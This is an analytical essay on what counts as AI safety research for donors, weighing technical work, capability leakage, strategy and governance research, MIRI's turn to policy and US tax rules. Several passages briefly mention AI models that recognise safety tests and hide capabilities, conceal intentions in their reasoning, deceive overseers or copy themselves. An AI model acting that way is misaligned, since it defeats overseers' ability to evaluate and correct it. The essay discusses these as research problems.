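In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), covers only technical research and explicitly excludes research on AI policy. It divides the field into assessing a system's risks, developing systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems after deployment by monitoring them and intervening. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Steinhardt and MIRI's Malo Bourgon.

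Yudkowsky's prediction that nobody would be working on the problem looks weaker because, twelve years later, people from the largest AI companies had put their names to a research agenda that includes specifying what an AI should do. But he had allowed in 2013 that companies might make some progress on this, and doubted it would extend to concepts as abstract as human values. The agenda doesn't show whether he was right to doubt that.

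The boundary of technical work has also moved. In 2013, Muehlhauser listed better forecasting as an alternative to friendly AI research. Song and colleagues count forecasts of AI progress and its effects on society as technical work, along with research on helping economic and security systems adapt. A donor who adopts their boundary would count a forecast of job losses, but not a study of which law to pass in response.

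The document calls technical solutions "necessary" but "not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. Its exclusion of policy research therefore sets its scope and doesn't rank technical work above policy research. If both a method and its adoption are necessary, the value of the next dollar for technical work depends on how likely developers are to use the results.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a better reason to treat technical safety as a separate field. Safety researchers have to show what a system can't be made to do, even by someone trying to provoke it, while most AI researchers try to show what it can do. A test score of 99.9 percent may satisfy an ordinary developer, but a safety researcher needs to know about the other 0.1 percent. This standard separates safety research from other AI research, but it isn't a reason to exclude policy work.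 It would also exclude some of what companies call alignment, such as making a chatbot more helpful on average.

Jha and colleagues, who distinguished three ideals of alignment, give further examples of technical projects that work against each other. A model that understands its situation better may make fewer mistakes but may also be better at recognizing a safety test and hiding what it can do. Training a model to produce inoffensive written reasoning may also teach it to conceal its intentions.

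They consider the objection that the three ideals rarely conflict in practice, and accept that some projects serve all of them, such as filtering harmful material out of training data. Outside evaluation can also help everyone, but evaluators still have to choose what to test, and an audit for racial bias won't show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave later research to measure how often reducing false statements also makes a model better at scheming. Even so, a donor who has ruled out policy work has to decide which dangers the technical work should address.

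### Building safety in from the start

Steinhardt objected in 2013 that technical work and outreach can substitute for each other. If researchers do enough technical work, they can produce a safety method that developers can add to a system they have already designed. If developers instead build safety in from the start, researchers have less to invent, but persuading developers to work that way takes much more outreach.

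This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who thought that safety had to be built in from the start. When safety needs both a method and its adoption, as in the earlier example, an extra percentage point of probability does more good on whichever is less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ground-up method has a 60 percent chance of existing in time and a 10 percent chance of adoption. A point of adoption then does six times as much good as a point for the method. If an add-on method has a 20 percent chance of existing and a 60 percent chance of adoption, a point for the method does three times as much good as a point of adoption. Unless persuasion is much more expensive than research, donors who believe in ground-up safety should be the ones funding outreach.

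Yudkowsky could avoid this conclusion if the people who solved the technical problem also built the AI. He told the group that he had never had much hope that handing safety results to a random project on the verge of destroying the world would work. He thought the project had to take safety seriously from the beginning, though it didn't have to be MIRI's own. The case for funding only technical work is therefore strongest when a careful group has a good chance of building the first very powerful AI. Anthropic took up part of this idea in 2023, arguing that safety research needs an institution that can work with large models and also prioritizes safety. If the leading developers are less careful, somebody has to persuade or compel them to take safety seriously.

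*Against racing to AGI* (2025) extends the objection to research that doesn't require a new design. Much safety research evaluates risks, and the paper argues that there is little to gain from learning that a system is dangerous if nobody can stop its development or release. This applies directly to risk assessment, one of the three areas in the Singapore agenda. The paper also argues that competition leaves researchers less time to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives. On this view, the ability to slow development makes technical research itself more productive. (MIRI later moved toward policy and outreach itself, a change that one reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed on the grounds that alignment research could not keep up.)

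A defender of technical work can reply that restraint only provides time, which somebody still has to use to find a method. Evaluations can also help create the political will to stop. Both points support technical work as part of a larger plan, which is a weaker claim than the narrow version of step 4.

### Capability leakage

The belief in ground-up safety has another drawback. According to the forum post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, people at the Singularity Institute said that friendliness research necessarily involves basic decisions about a system's design, and that these are also decisions about how to build a general AI. A group that published its solutions could therefore help less careful groups build a powerful AI without the safety features. This is capability leakage, in which safety research also helps people build more powerful systems.

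In 2015, Gooen and Shovelain proposed a simple model in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. In their model, the world needs G more units of research to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and F more units to know how to build a friendly one. The AI will be friendly if researchers reach F first and unfriendly if they reach G first.

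The "friendliness ratio" is F/G. A project's "leakage ratio" is the amount of general AI research it reveals for each unit of friendly AI research it produces. In the model, a project helps only if its leakage ratio is below G/F.

In the post's example, F is 2,000 and G is 200, so the friendliness ratio is 10 and the limit on leakage is 0.1. A project that produces 20 units of friendly AI research and leaks 1 unit leaves 1,980 and 199 still to do. The ratio falls to about 9.95, so the project has helped a little. If it produces the same 20 units but leaks 4, it leaves 1,980 and 196. The ratio rises to about 10.1, so the project has made things worse.

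Gooen and Shovelain illustrate the test with three imaginary projects. A rat simulation fails with a leakage ratio of 0.17, a mathematics paper passes with 0.09, and "technical FAI advocacy" does best with 0.07. The ratios are invented, but the example shows how leakage could favor advocacy even for a donor who cares only about getting friendly AI research done in time.

Their second model adds time and sets a much stricter test. Keep the same F and G, and suppose, again with invented figures, that the rest of the world produces 10 units of general AI research and 5 units of friendly AI research a year. For friendly AI research to finish first, the world has to produce it more than ten times as fast as general AI research. A safety group that leaks nothing must therefore produce more than 95 units a year, and each unit it leaks per year raises that requirement by 10. If it leaks 1 unit a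 year, it must produce more than 105, which means a leakage ratio below 0.01. A project can therefore pass the first test's limit of 0.1 and still belong to a plan that fails.

The argument relies most on the assumption that everything depends on which threshold researchers reach first. One commenter on the post called this "the most controversial, and hopefully false, assumption". If people can study and correct an AI for years as it develops, knowledge of how to build one is less dangerous, and some of it may be necessary for the safety work.

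A commenter called jessicat offered a different model, in which safety researchers might find a way to turn the friendly AI problem into an ordinary AI problem, so that any sufficiently capable system could run the solution. She expected this step to take less research than building an AGI and to leak relatively little. She thought the danger would come afterward, when a careful group needed capabilities that could also produce an unfriendly AI and would have to develop them in secret. The person who replied doubted that anyone could keep such a secret for more than about 20 years.

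The model also assumes that nobody else would have discovered the leaked units. If other laboratories would soon have found 3 of the units leaked by the project that leaks 4, its counterfactual leakage is close to 1 unit, and it passes the first test after all. This reply works well for a small charity working on ideas that large companies are already pursuing, but less well if the charity claims its ideas are unusually original.

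### What later evidence shows about leakage

Whether safety research advances capabilities again depends partly on the definition of alignment. Under the first of the three ideals that Jha and colleagues describe, an AI is aligned if it reliably does what people want, so nearly all progress in alignment also improves capability. They quote OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. That paper counted unhelpful and untruthful answers as alignment failures, and correcting those also makes a better product. Research into whether a model is hiding a dangerous goal has a less obvious commercial use.

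*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back capability development directly, because developers can't make good use of systems they can't control. If so, solving those problems could speed up AI development, though the paper doesn't measure this effect. Developers would also be more willing to adopt safety methods, and adoption was the weak point in Steinhardt's trade-off. A method that makes an AI more useful is likely to spread without a campaign, but it also leaks more into capability development. Refusing to fund any such method would avoid the leakage but give up the methods that companies are most likely to use.

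The 2026 forum post on safety papers examines the reverse question of whether safety research needs more capable AI. It used a language model to score 477 contributions from 2019 to 2025. Only 2.7 percent needed the most advanced models for their central result. Another 32.9 percent benefited from stronger models but could have established their result without the most advanced ones, and the remaining 64.4 percent used weaker models or none.

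These figures weaken the argument that safety-minded people must build more powerful AI in order to study it. The argument is stronger for influential work, since 7.3 percent of the most cited quarter of the papers needed the most advanced models. The paper calls its results descriptive and doesn't estimate what faster or slower AI progress would have caused. The figures also don't measure leakage, because a paper that uses an old model can still contain an idea that improves a new one.

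The figures also bear on an objection from Karnofsky. In 2013, he thought that many of the hardest problems would be easier to solve later, with more advanced AI as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that there might be too little time by then, and that an AI capable of helping might not be safe. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* reports that stronger models have since done much of the scoring, classifying and data generation in safety experiments, which is consistent with Karnofsky's view. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities, because it is harder to measure. In that case, waiting for better tools could leave safety research further behind capabilities.

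Safety research can also help people who already have a powerful AI and want to misuse it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behavior in fine detail could help a malicious user as much as a responsible one. It proposes looking for methods that reduce the risk of an AI takeover without providing such detailed control, rather than giving up on alignment. It also recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of possible misuse. A donor could ask for the same assessment, along with an estimate of capability leakage, before funding the research.

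## The case for counting strategy and governance research

A donor who asks for an estimate of capability leakage needs facts that no safety experiment can supply, such as how close other laboratories are to building an AGI. Other judgments about technical work also depend on such facts. A safety method that takes 15 years to develop won't help with a dangerous system that arrives in five, and a method that only careful developers would use will do little if a careless developer builds an AGI first. The broad research definition includes the study of when AGI will arrive and who will build it, because nobody can choose well among technical projects without some answer to these questions.

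Suppose a donor has $1 million for one of two technical projects (the numbers are again invented). One is a new design that is safe from the ground up. It does 10 units of good if powerful AI is 20 years away and none if it is five years away. The other is a monitoring tool that does 2 units of good if powerful AI is 20 years away and 4 if it is five. If the donor thinks both timelines are equally likely, the design does 5 units of good on average and the tool 3, so the donor funds the design. A perfect forecast would let the donor pick the better project in either case, for an average of 7 units. The forecast adds 2 units of good on average, although it doesn't itself make any system safer.

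Real forecasts are worth less. A forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, whichever date is true, raises the average only from 5 to 5.8. A forecast that is right two thirds of the time or less adds nothing, because the donor would fund the design whatever the forecaster predicted. Strategy research helps only if it is reliable enough to change a decision and somebody acts on it.

### Muehlhauser's proposal and the reactor study

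In 2012, the year before MIRI turned to mathematics, Muehlhauser listed strategic research among the things donors could fund to reduce AI risk. He admitted that it is often hard to tell whether such an analysis will be useful, but thought the alternative was to act blindly. He wanted money for projects including economic models of self-improving AI and a study of which research topics people should avoid discussing in public. His institute had already begun to examine why some scientists abandon research they come to think is dangerous. He told donors that the Future of Humanity Institute probably had an advantage over his own in this kind of work.

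Muehlhauser's example of what strategic research can do came from nuclear power. In 1975, a team under Norman Rasmussen completed WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The team traced how failures of individual parts could combine into an accident and estimated the probability of each path. According to the NRC's short history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the team foresaw that small coolant leaks and operator error would contribute significantly to the danger. In 1979, a small leak and the operators' response to it caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Muehlhauser thought the accident might not have happened if people had heeded Rasmussen.

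*The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a later investigation, concluded that the example had little relevance to whether people can know what to do about AI. Many people were already worried about reactors, and the original analysis was highly specific to reactors. It contained a huge number of small predictions instead of a few salient ones, so some were likely to fit whatever accident came first. A reader of Muehlhauser's proposal also asked how a policymaker could have known in advance to listen to Rasmussen and not to the other experts.

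Rasmussen's team also had the advantage of studying reactors that already existed. It could list their parts and estimate how often each one failed, which nobody in 2012 could do for a superintelligent machine. The example therefore supports careful study of systems already in use more than it supports forecasts about systems nobody has built.

### When strategy research is worth most

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson made a more general argument in an essay that also explained the founding of Convergence, an organization for research on existential-risk strategy. They define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". It comes after values research, which is about what the goal should be, and before tactics research, which is about how to carry out part of a plan. For example, how to divide money among existential risks is a strategic question,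 while how to build trust between the US and Chinese governments over AI is a tactical one.

Proponents of strategy research argue that people who skip the strategic level still have a strategy, but one they haven't examined. Such people might try to persuade influential people of whatever seems important, which can do harm if they approach the wrong officials or approach them badly.

Rozendal and his coauthors expect the total value of research at each level to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the goal is unclear and the questions are hard to separate. It speeds up as each good answer helps researchers drop irrelevant questions and find better ones. It slows again once they have answered the big questions or found them intractable. At that point, the next dollar does more good at the level below. The coauthors thought that people working on existential risk had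 roughly settled their values but not their strategy, so extra money should go to strategy research.

This curve has different implications for donors than the logarithmic one used earlier, on which the first dollars are always the most valuable. Suppose the total value of a line of research is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(5 − x)), where x is the amount of research already done. A small addition then does about 14 times as much good when x is 5 as when x is 1, but by the time x reaches 9 it does only as much good as it did at 1. A tiny strategy budget may mean that the field is badly neglected, or that it is still in the slow early stretch. In the second case, a small gift achieves little by itself, but a funder who can pay for enough research to get through the slow stretch and the faster gains that follow may still find it worthwhile.

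The essay supports the curve by reasoning, without data from past fields, and its authors had an organization to launch. They also said their advice would fail under some conditions. If human-level AI is close, or governments are about to make decisions that are hard to reverse, acting on today's best guess may do more good than a careful plan that arrives late. The authors were unsure how much time remained, and were reluctant to assume it was short because hurried action can do harm.

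A donor who thinks the big strategic questions are now either answered or stuck can accept the S-curve model and still fund research outside the narrow definition. If the donor is right, the next dollar would do most good in tactics rather than strategy, and tactics includes much of governance research.

### A definition tested on four projects

A donor who counts strategy research as friendly AI research still needs a rule for what belongs in the field. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* offers a rule with two clauses.

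The first clause covers research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and on which types of research could minimize that risk. The institute's examples include a list of technical problems, with an argument that solving them would reduce the risk; an argument that an existing list is misguided; and a way to measure properties that make a system more or less likely to cause a catastrophe. This is strategy research of a limited kind, because the clause is about which *research* would help. A paper arguing that donors should pay for lobbyists instead might not qualify.

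The second clause covers technical research that, if successful, could help reduce the existential risk from highly impactful AI to extremely low levels. Examples include designing objectives that give a system no reason to deceive its overseers or amass resources, and protecting advanced AI from cyberattacks.

The institute then lists work that doesn't automatically count, such as preventing collisions between self-driving cars or making AI more competent in general. Either can still count if it is part of a "coherent plan" to generalize the work and apply it to existential risk.

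In an interpretability study, researchers might look inside a model for signs that it would act dangerously in situations unlike its training. Such a study qualifies under the second clause, because the institute accepts interpretability insofar as it helps people judge whether a system's future behavior could cause a catastrophe. A study that used the same tools only to correct translation errors would need a further plan to qualify.

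A forecast of when AI will match human researchers is harder to classify, because it doesn't make a system safer and a date alone doesn't describe a route to catastrophe. It qualifies under the first clause if the forecaster uses the date to identify which failures are most likely or which safety projects could finish in time. The researchers who met in Singapore in 2025 counted forecasts of AI progress as technical work without requiring this extra step.

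Suppose a researcher studies how two countries could check that neither is secretly training an AI more powerful than a treaty allows. Designing a chip that records its own computations can qualify under the definition's second clause, although none of the institute's examples mentions treaties. Studying which inspections each government would accept doesn't qualify, because that work is neither technical nor an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe. A working treaty would need both the chip and the inspections, so the definition here separates projects by method even when they contribute to the same reduction in risk.

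A bias audit of software that predicts reoffending is almost exactly the institute's example of work that doesn't count automatically. It could count if the auditors were developing a way to detect concealed behavior and had a plan for using it on more dangerous models.

The broad research definition would also include the bare forecast and the inspection study. Adding the institute's requirement of a coherent plan would exclude most bias audits. A donor can ask any applicant for such a plan, but plans are easy to write, and the donor still has to judge whether the plan would work.

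### Safety as a property of institutions

The arguments so far treat governance research as a guide or supplement to technical work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is compatible with this view, because its contributors accepted that managing AI's risks will ultimately depend on choices such as whether to make technical solutions part of effective risk management. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 go further and argue that safety is a property of an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, which would mean that nobody can make an AI safe by working on the AI alone.

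Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue this from the history of industrial accidents. (AUC is a score for a model's performance on a test.) Engineers usually check whether each component meets its specification, but components that all meet their specifications can still interact in unforeseen ways and cause an accident. For instance, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. But the passenger jet's version had important differences that pilots didn't know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

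Somebody often knows about the danger before a disaster. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues see similar hazards in AI companies that treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, or whose safety reviewers can't veto a release. They don't think a company can fix this by appointing an official critic. In experiments on group decisions, assigned devil's advocates had limited effects when the other participants knew the dissent was an exercise.

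These cases all come from known disasters, so they can't show how much a rushed schedule or a powerless reviewer raises the risk. The paper also rejects framing risk in terms of AI takeover, arguing that hypothetical inventions distract from how harm arises in real systems. Its evidence may apply to takeover anyway, since a company whose staff can't delay a flawed product would have the same weakness when the product is far more dangerous.

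*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that the most consequential failure may be that society loses its ability to notice and correct errors. It recommends that every safety review assess whether an AI system improves or weakens that ability in the institution using it. This is a useful question, but the claim that the loss matters more than any single disaster is a judgment not backed by measurement.

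Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI that perfectly serves its company can still harm people if the company's goals conflict with theirs. In their example, a person's wish for connection becomes an engagement score in a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. They want developers and policymakers to align AI and institutions at the same time, using "thick models of value" that record people's reasons as well as their choices. They describe these models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

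In *Pluralism in AI Governance*, Wa Nkongolo (2026) builds on this idea and treats regulation as the way to turn public values into enforceable duties, such as mandatory impact assessments. The paper compares the approaches of six jurisdictions, including the European Union, China and South Africa. It shows that governments disagree about which values to protect, but it does not show which approach has made AI safer.

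*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) attacks the narrow definition most directly. It first argues that alignment has no fixed target, because people disagree about values and may change them under the influence of AI. Even with a fixed target, it argues, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will always meet it. In the worst case, checking a property of a neural network over all possible inputs is computationally intractable, and for more general systems no procedure can do it. Finally, individually aligned systems can still cause harm together or through their effects on society.

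For the last claim, Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues, who compared single AI agents with organizations of several agents, all using models trained to follow the same written ethical principles. The organizations did better on business goals but worse on ethics. Großmann admits that no study of this kind established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so the harm may come from ordinary flaws in the individual agents that show up only in groups.

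In another of Großmann's examples, software sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. The police then record more crime there, and the software sends still more police. This can happen without the kind of flawed model described above, even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

The argument about guarantees proves less than the paper's title suggests. Großmann concedes that worst-case proofs don't rule out success in restricted settings, and a donor can value a lower chance of failure without a guarantee. Nobody can verify a government or a company over all possible situations either, so the same reasoning gives no advantage to governance research. The argument about groups matters more for defining friendly AI research. A defender of technical work could reply that research on groups of agents is also technical. Großmann answers that the same problem then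 arises when the group interacts with laws, markets and people. Großmann still values alignment research, but wants money spent now on making institutions more resilient, without waiting for a solution that may never come.

If institutions matter this much, people who study AI takeover have reasons to work with people who study unfair or unaccountable AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they do. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5 percent contained both safety and ethics keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one community. The best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58 percent of the shortest chains of coauthors linking the two communities.

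That last figure is less striking than it looks, because shuffling the labels at random still gives 52.9 percent. About half of the authors in the network had also worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller trace the split to complaints that attention to remote catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms, and that calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on. They propose joint conferences, shared benchmarks and shared tools, such as using interpretability methods in bias audits. Their coauthorship data show that the communities are separate, but can't show whether uniting them would reduce any risk.

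### Objections to a broader field

A broad label could let in work with no bearing on catastrophe, and Dönmez and Falenska (2026) give that worry some support in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*. They reviewed 281 papers on language technology and labeled what each was trying to align a system to do. The most common label was "underspecified", though the labels came from titles and abstracts, so some of these papers may be clearer in their full text. Authors also rarely gave a theoretical reason for their choices. The word "sociotechnical" also varies in meaning. Dönmez and Falenska use it for socially desirable behavior by an AI system, while Edelman and colleagues include the companies, markets and states around the system, and warn that it could become an umbrella term that guides nobody.

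"Alignment" has the same problem among technical researchers, so the narrow definition doesn't avoid it. Requiring a plan, as the Future of Life Institute does, is a better remedy because it works for any kind of research. Großmann would resist such a filter because he thinks nobody can identify catastrophic risks in advance, since small changes in a complex society can grow and combine. That is a reason to fund some broad monitoring. But if the whole field were defined that way, almost any study of AI and society would count, and a donor would have no way to choose.

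A second worry is that strategy questions are too ill-defined to absorb much money. In 2017, a recruiter for the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy program wrote that the main shortage was of people who could turn a tangled question into answerable ones, and that the only good way to recognize them was by their past success. The recruiter later withdrew support for the piece. A commenter on the Convergence essay was more pessimistic, and thought researchers had already found nearly all the important considerations that this method could reliably find. The commenter added that Convergence could refute this by producing valuable results within a few years.

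Rozendal and colleagues advise donors to accept many failures for the sake of a few large successes, though they concede that strategy projects are hard to judge even after they end. This advice suits a large funder better than someone making a single gift. A small donor can avoid much of the difficulty of judging results by funding work on a narrow question, such as whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, because an expert can at least check whether the researcher has answered it.

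A correct answer changes nothing if nobody uses it. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank that showed how badly rising interest rates could hurt the bank's bonds. The risk staff responded by changing assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run by its depositors.

The regulator had commissioned Rasmussen's study, so it had a user from the start. But critics attacked its calculations, and an outside committee praised the method while calling some of the numbers "indefensible". The committee also objected that the reassuring executive summary ignored the uncertainty. The NRC accepted these findings and told its staff to use the method with caution. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later revived the method, and in the 1990s every US nuclear plant submitted a risk assessment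 of this kind.

The analysis was therefore ready when regulators wanted it, which is some defense of research that nobody uses at first. A donor who fears a permanent catastrophe can't count on a smaller accident to create demand for research, so before paying for a study, they should ask who will use it and for which decision. Rozendal and his coauthors accept that the money would do more good in lobbying if enough usable knowledge already exists and few people are willing to act on it.

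## The case for counting policy work and advocacy

Some people think AI policy now has plenty of usable proposals and too few people trying to get them adopted, so they prefer the widest definition of friendly AI research, which includes advocacy. A meeting with a senator isn't research in the ordinary sense, but a donor who wants to lower the risk from AI has a reason to count it, because findings help only when somebody acts on them.

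Suppose a laboratory invents a test that reveals whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities. A policy researcher works out who should run the test and what should happen when a model fails. A lawyer writes this up as a bill, and a lobbyist finds a legislator to sponsor it. Careful companies might use the test anyway, but it protects people from careless ones only if the bill passes and a regulator enforces it. A donor who held the narrow definition would consider funding only the laboratory, even if only the lawyer was short of money.

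### From research to lobbying

In 2025, Rethink Priorities commissioned the researcher Michael Dickens to look for neglected projects across AI safety. He limited his search to two areas, advocacy about existential risk and the effect of advanced AI on animals, and picked two top projects in each. His top projects on existential risk were talking to policymakers and writing legislation.

Dickens first chose policy over technical research, mostly because technical research gets much more money. Philanthropists favor it, and AI companies pay for much of it. The companies also spend money on policy, but Dickens thought most of that went toward opposing safety rules. He added that several large funders were already looking for neglected technical projects, and he doubted he was well placed to spot any they had missed.

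A shortage of money is no reason to give if the work can't succeed. Dickens thought that technical research and policy were both unlikely to prevent extinction, but he was more hopeful about policy. He thought people understand alignment well enough to be fairly confident that they are nowhere near solving it, while it is less clear what good regulation would take. He also pointed to public support for regulation and to SB 1047, a California safety bill that passed the legislature and failed only because of a veto. His first reason depends on not knowing how hard policy work is. A donor who doesn't know how hard a problem is should give some weight to its being easy, but someone with long experience in Congress might know more than Dickens did and be less hopeful.

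Dickens then chose advocacy over policy research. A new law needs both, but far more people were doing research. One estimate he cites, based on LinkedIn data, is three governance researchers for every advocate. Dickens thought researchers already had some idea of how to regulate AI, so further studies would bring diminishing returns, while hardly anyone was turning existing research into bills. Legislators often sponsor bills that outsiders have written, and asking a legislator to sponsor a finished bill is easier than asking them to produce one. Law firms that specialize in drafting bills could do most of the writing without knowing much about AI.

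Dickens spent little time on which policies are best, because he thought many would help and that legislators could combine them. But he also wrote that nobody knows how to write safety standards that would prevent extinction, which is the kind of question policy researchers study. A moratorium on the most advanced AI development, which he considers the best outcome, partly avoids this problem because nobody has to define what makes an advanced AI safe until the moratorium ends. It still requires a definition of what to forbid and a way to catch violators. He listed the enforcement of a pause among the ideas that need more attention, so researchers have work to do even on this policy.

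Both choices depend on how soon transformative AI, meaning AI able to radically change society, will arrive. Dickens put the chance of this happening within five years at 25 to 75 percent. He thought the field should ideally study AI policy for 10 or 20 years, reach a consensus, and only then campaign for the policies it had agreed on, but he expected the consensus to come too late. He also thought most safety work is most useful if transformative AI is at least two decades away, so work suited to an early arrival would be neglected even if the chance of one were only 10 percent.

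The logarithmic rule can be used to check this last claim. Suppose that some work helps only if AI arrives early and the rest only if it arrives late, and that the two kinds are equally productive when they help. The best split of the money then matches the probabilities, so if the chance of an early arrival is 10 percent, work for that case should get 10 percent of the money. If it gets only 5 percent (an invented figure), the next dollar does about twice as much good there as in work for a late arrival. If the chance is 25 percent and the share is still 5 percent, the next dollar does about six times as much good there.

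The weak point is the assumption that advocacy is well suited to a future in which advanced AI arrives soon. Legislatures are slow, and treaties take even longer. Dickens left direct work on an international treaty off his list of top projects because he saw little political will for one and didn't know how to go about it. If a serious law takes eight years to pass and enforce, short timelines count against lobbying for it as much as against a long research program.

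Dickens acknowledges the limits of his work. He spent three months on it, and gave only an hour to some topics that could have filled a doctoral dissertation. He had no background in policy, though he spoke to people who did, and he expected that important things were happening that he didn't know about. He also did not seriously try to estimate how much money goes to research and how much to advocacy, although his argument depends mostly on neglectedness. In the executive summary, Rethink Priorities mentions quick estimates that put spending on implementation below 10 percent of spending on research. Dickens himself gives only his impression that research gets much more.

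### Why MIRI put policy first

MIRI, which had turned to mathematics in 2013 because nobody else was doing it, later reached a similar conclusion. By the end of 2020, its leaders had judged that a newer research program, which involved more engineering, had largely failed. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute changed its strategy in 2023 and adopted three objectives: to work toward an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a wide audience, and to continue some research, partly to support the other two aims. MIRI called public communication and policy change its "new top priority" in its *April 2024 Newsletter*.

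MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In late 2023 it polled most of its researchers, and their median guess was that AGI was nine years away. But the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. At a Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save the world, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

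Yudkowsky thought the minimum adequate response was an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, which governments would enforce under an international agreement. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to later shut down a dangerous project or the whole field.

The failure of MIRI's own research is weaker evidence about technical work elsewhere. One commenter on the update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed medium for light, before Einstein produced a theory that didn't need it. On this view, the field needs more people with different starting points, and a general move into policy would make them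 harder to find.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She accepted that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better at research. She wanted technical work that would support regulation, such as research on safety standards. She also thought persuading decision-makers at AI companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Her proposal is hard to place under any of the three definitions because it uses technical work to influence policy.

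Since then, MIRI has mostly done what it announced. Its Technical Governance Team drafted an example international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller in 2025. MIRI (2025) reported that its staff were spending more time with policymakers in Washington and that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee. In 2026, according to *Announcing* (2026), MIRI started a daily news service called AI StopWatch, promoted a documentary about AI, and asked readers to press their representatives for an international halt.

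MIRI sought $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years and raised just over $1.8 million, plus $1.6 million in matching funds. During the campaign, its staff said MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual projects that each had a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying every one. Donors who give on those terms are relying on MIRI's judgment, because it is much easier to count books and briefings than to measure a change in the chance of a treaty.

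### The price of giving to a lobbying group

US law makes it cheaper to give to researchers than to lobbyists. Most charities are 501(c)(3) organizations under the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but these charities can do only limited lobbying and can't take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby without limit, as long as its main purpose is social welfare, but gifts to it aren't deductible. MIRI is a 501(c)(3), and one of its staff said, in answer to a forum question from Roko, that this status limits its work in Washington.

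A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that donors should move their money from 501(c)(3) research charities to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. The author reasoned that without a law, any company can ignore the results of safety research when acting on them would be slow or expensive. Laws can also slow the AI race and give researchers more time. Research charities already receive large grants, while safety groups spend far less on lobbying than the AI industry does. Private foundations mostly avoid 501(c)(4) groups because of the extra legal procedure, and some large funders that could give to them worry about their own reputations. The author therefore thought individual donors would have to provide the money.

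The post also includes an estimate of what the lost deduction costs, using a donor who earns $5 million a year and gives $1 million to a research charity. Under a federal rule that began in 2026, gifts up to 0.5 percent of income earn no deduction, which excludes the first $25,000. The donor can deduct the other $975,000, which saves at most 35 percent of that amount in tax, or $341,250. At that rate, the gift costs the donor $658,750, the same as giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4).

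For this donor, a dollar of lobbying has to do at least 1.52 times as much good as a dollar of research. In the earlier example with invented budgets, the next dollar did twice as much good in advocacy as in technical work, and 1.67 times as much as in strategy and governance research. Advocacy would still come first, but only narrowly ahead of strategy and governance research. State tax deductions can raise the threshold further, and gifts of stock need a separate calculation. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 faces no threshold, because the whole gift falls within the first 0.5 percent of income.

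One commenter replied that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than legal form. MIRI, PauseAI US and Palisade all do advocacy as 501(c)(3) charities, and lobbying is only one kind of advocacy. The same donor could therefore give one of these charities the full $1 million at a personal cost of $658,750. The author agreed about the distinction, but thought legal form still helped show who else could pay, since foundations and employers' matching programs can support a 501(c)(3). The commenter doubted that this made much difference in practice, saying that nearly all such charities were also short of money because most large funders disliked advocacy about existential risk, whatever a group's legal form.

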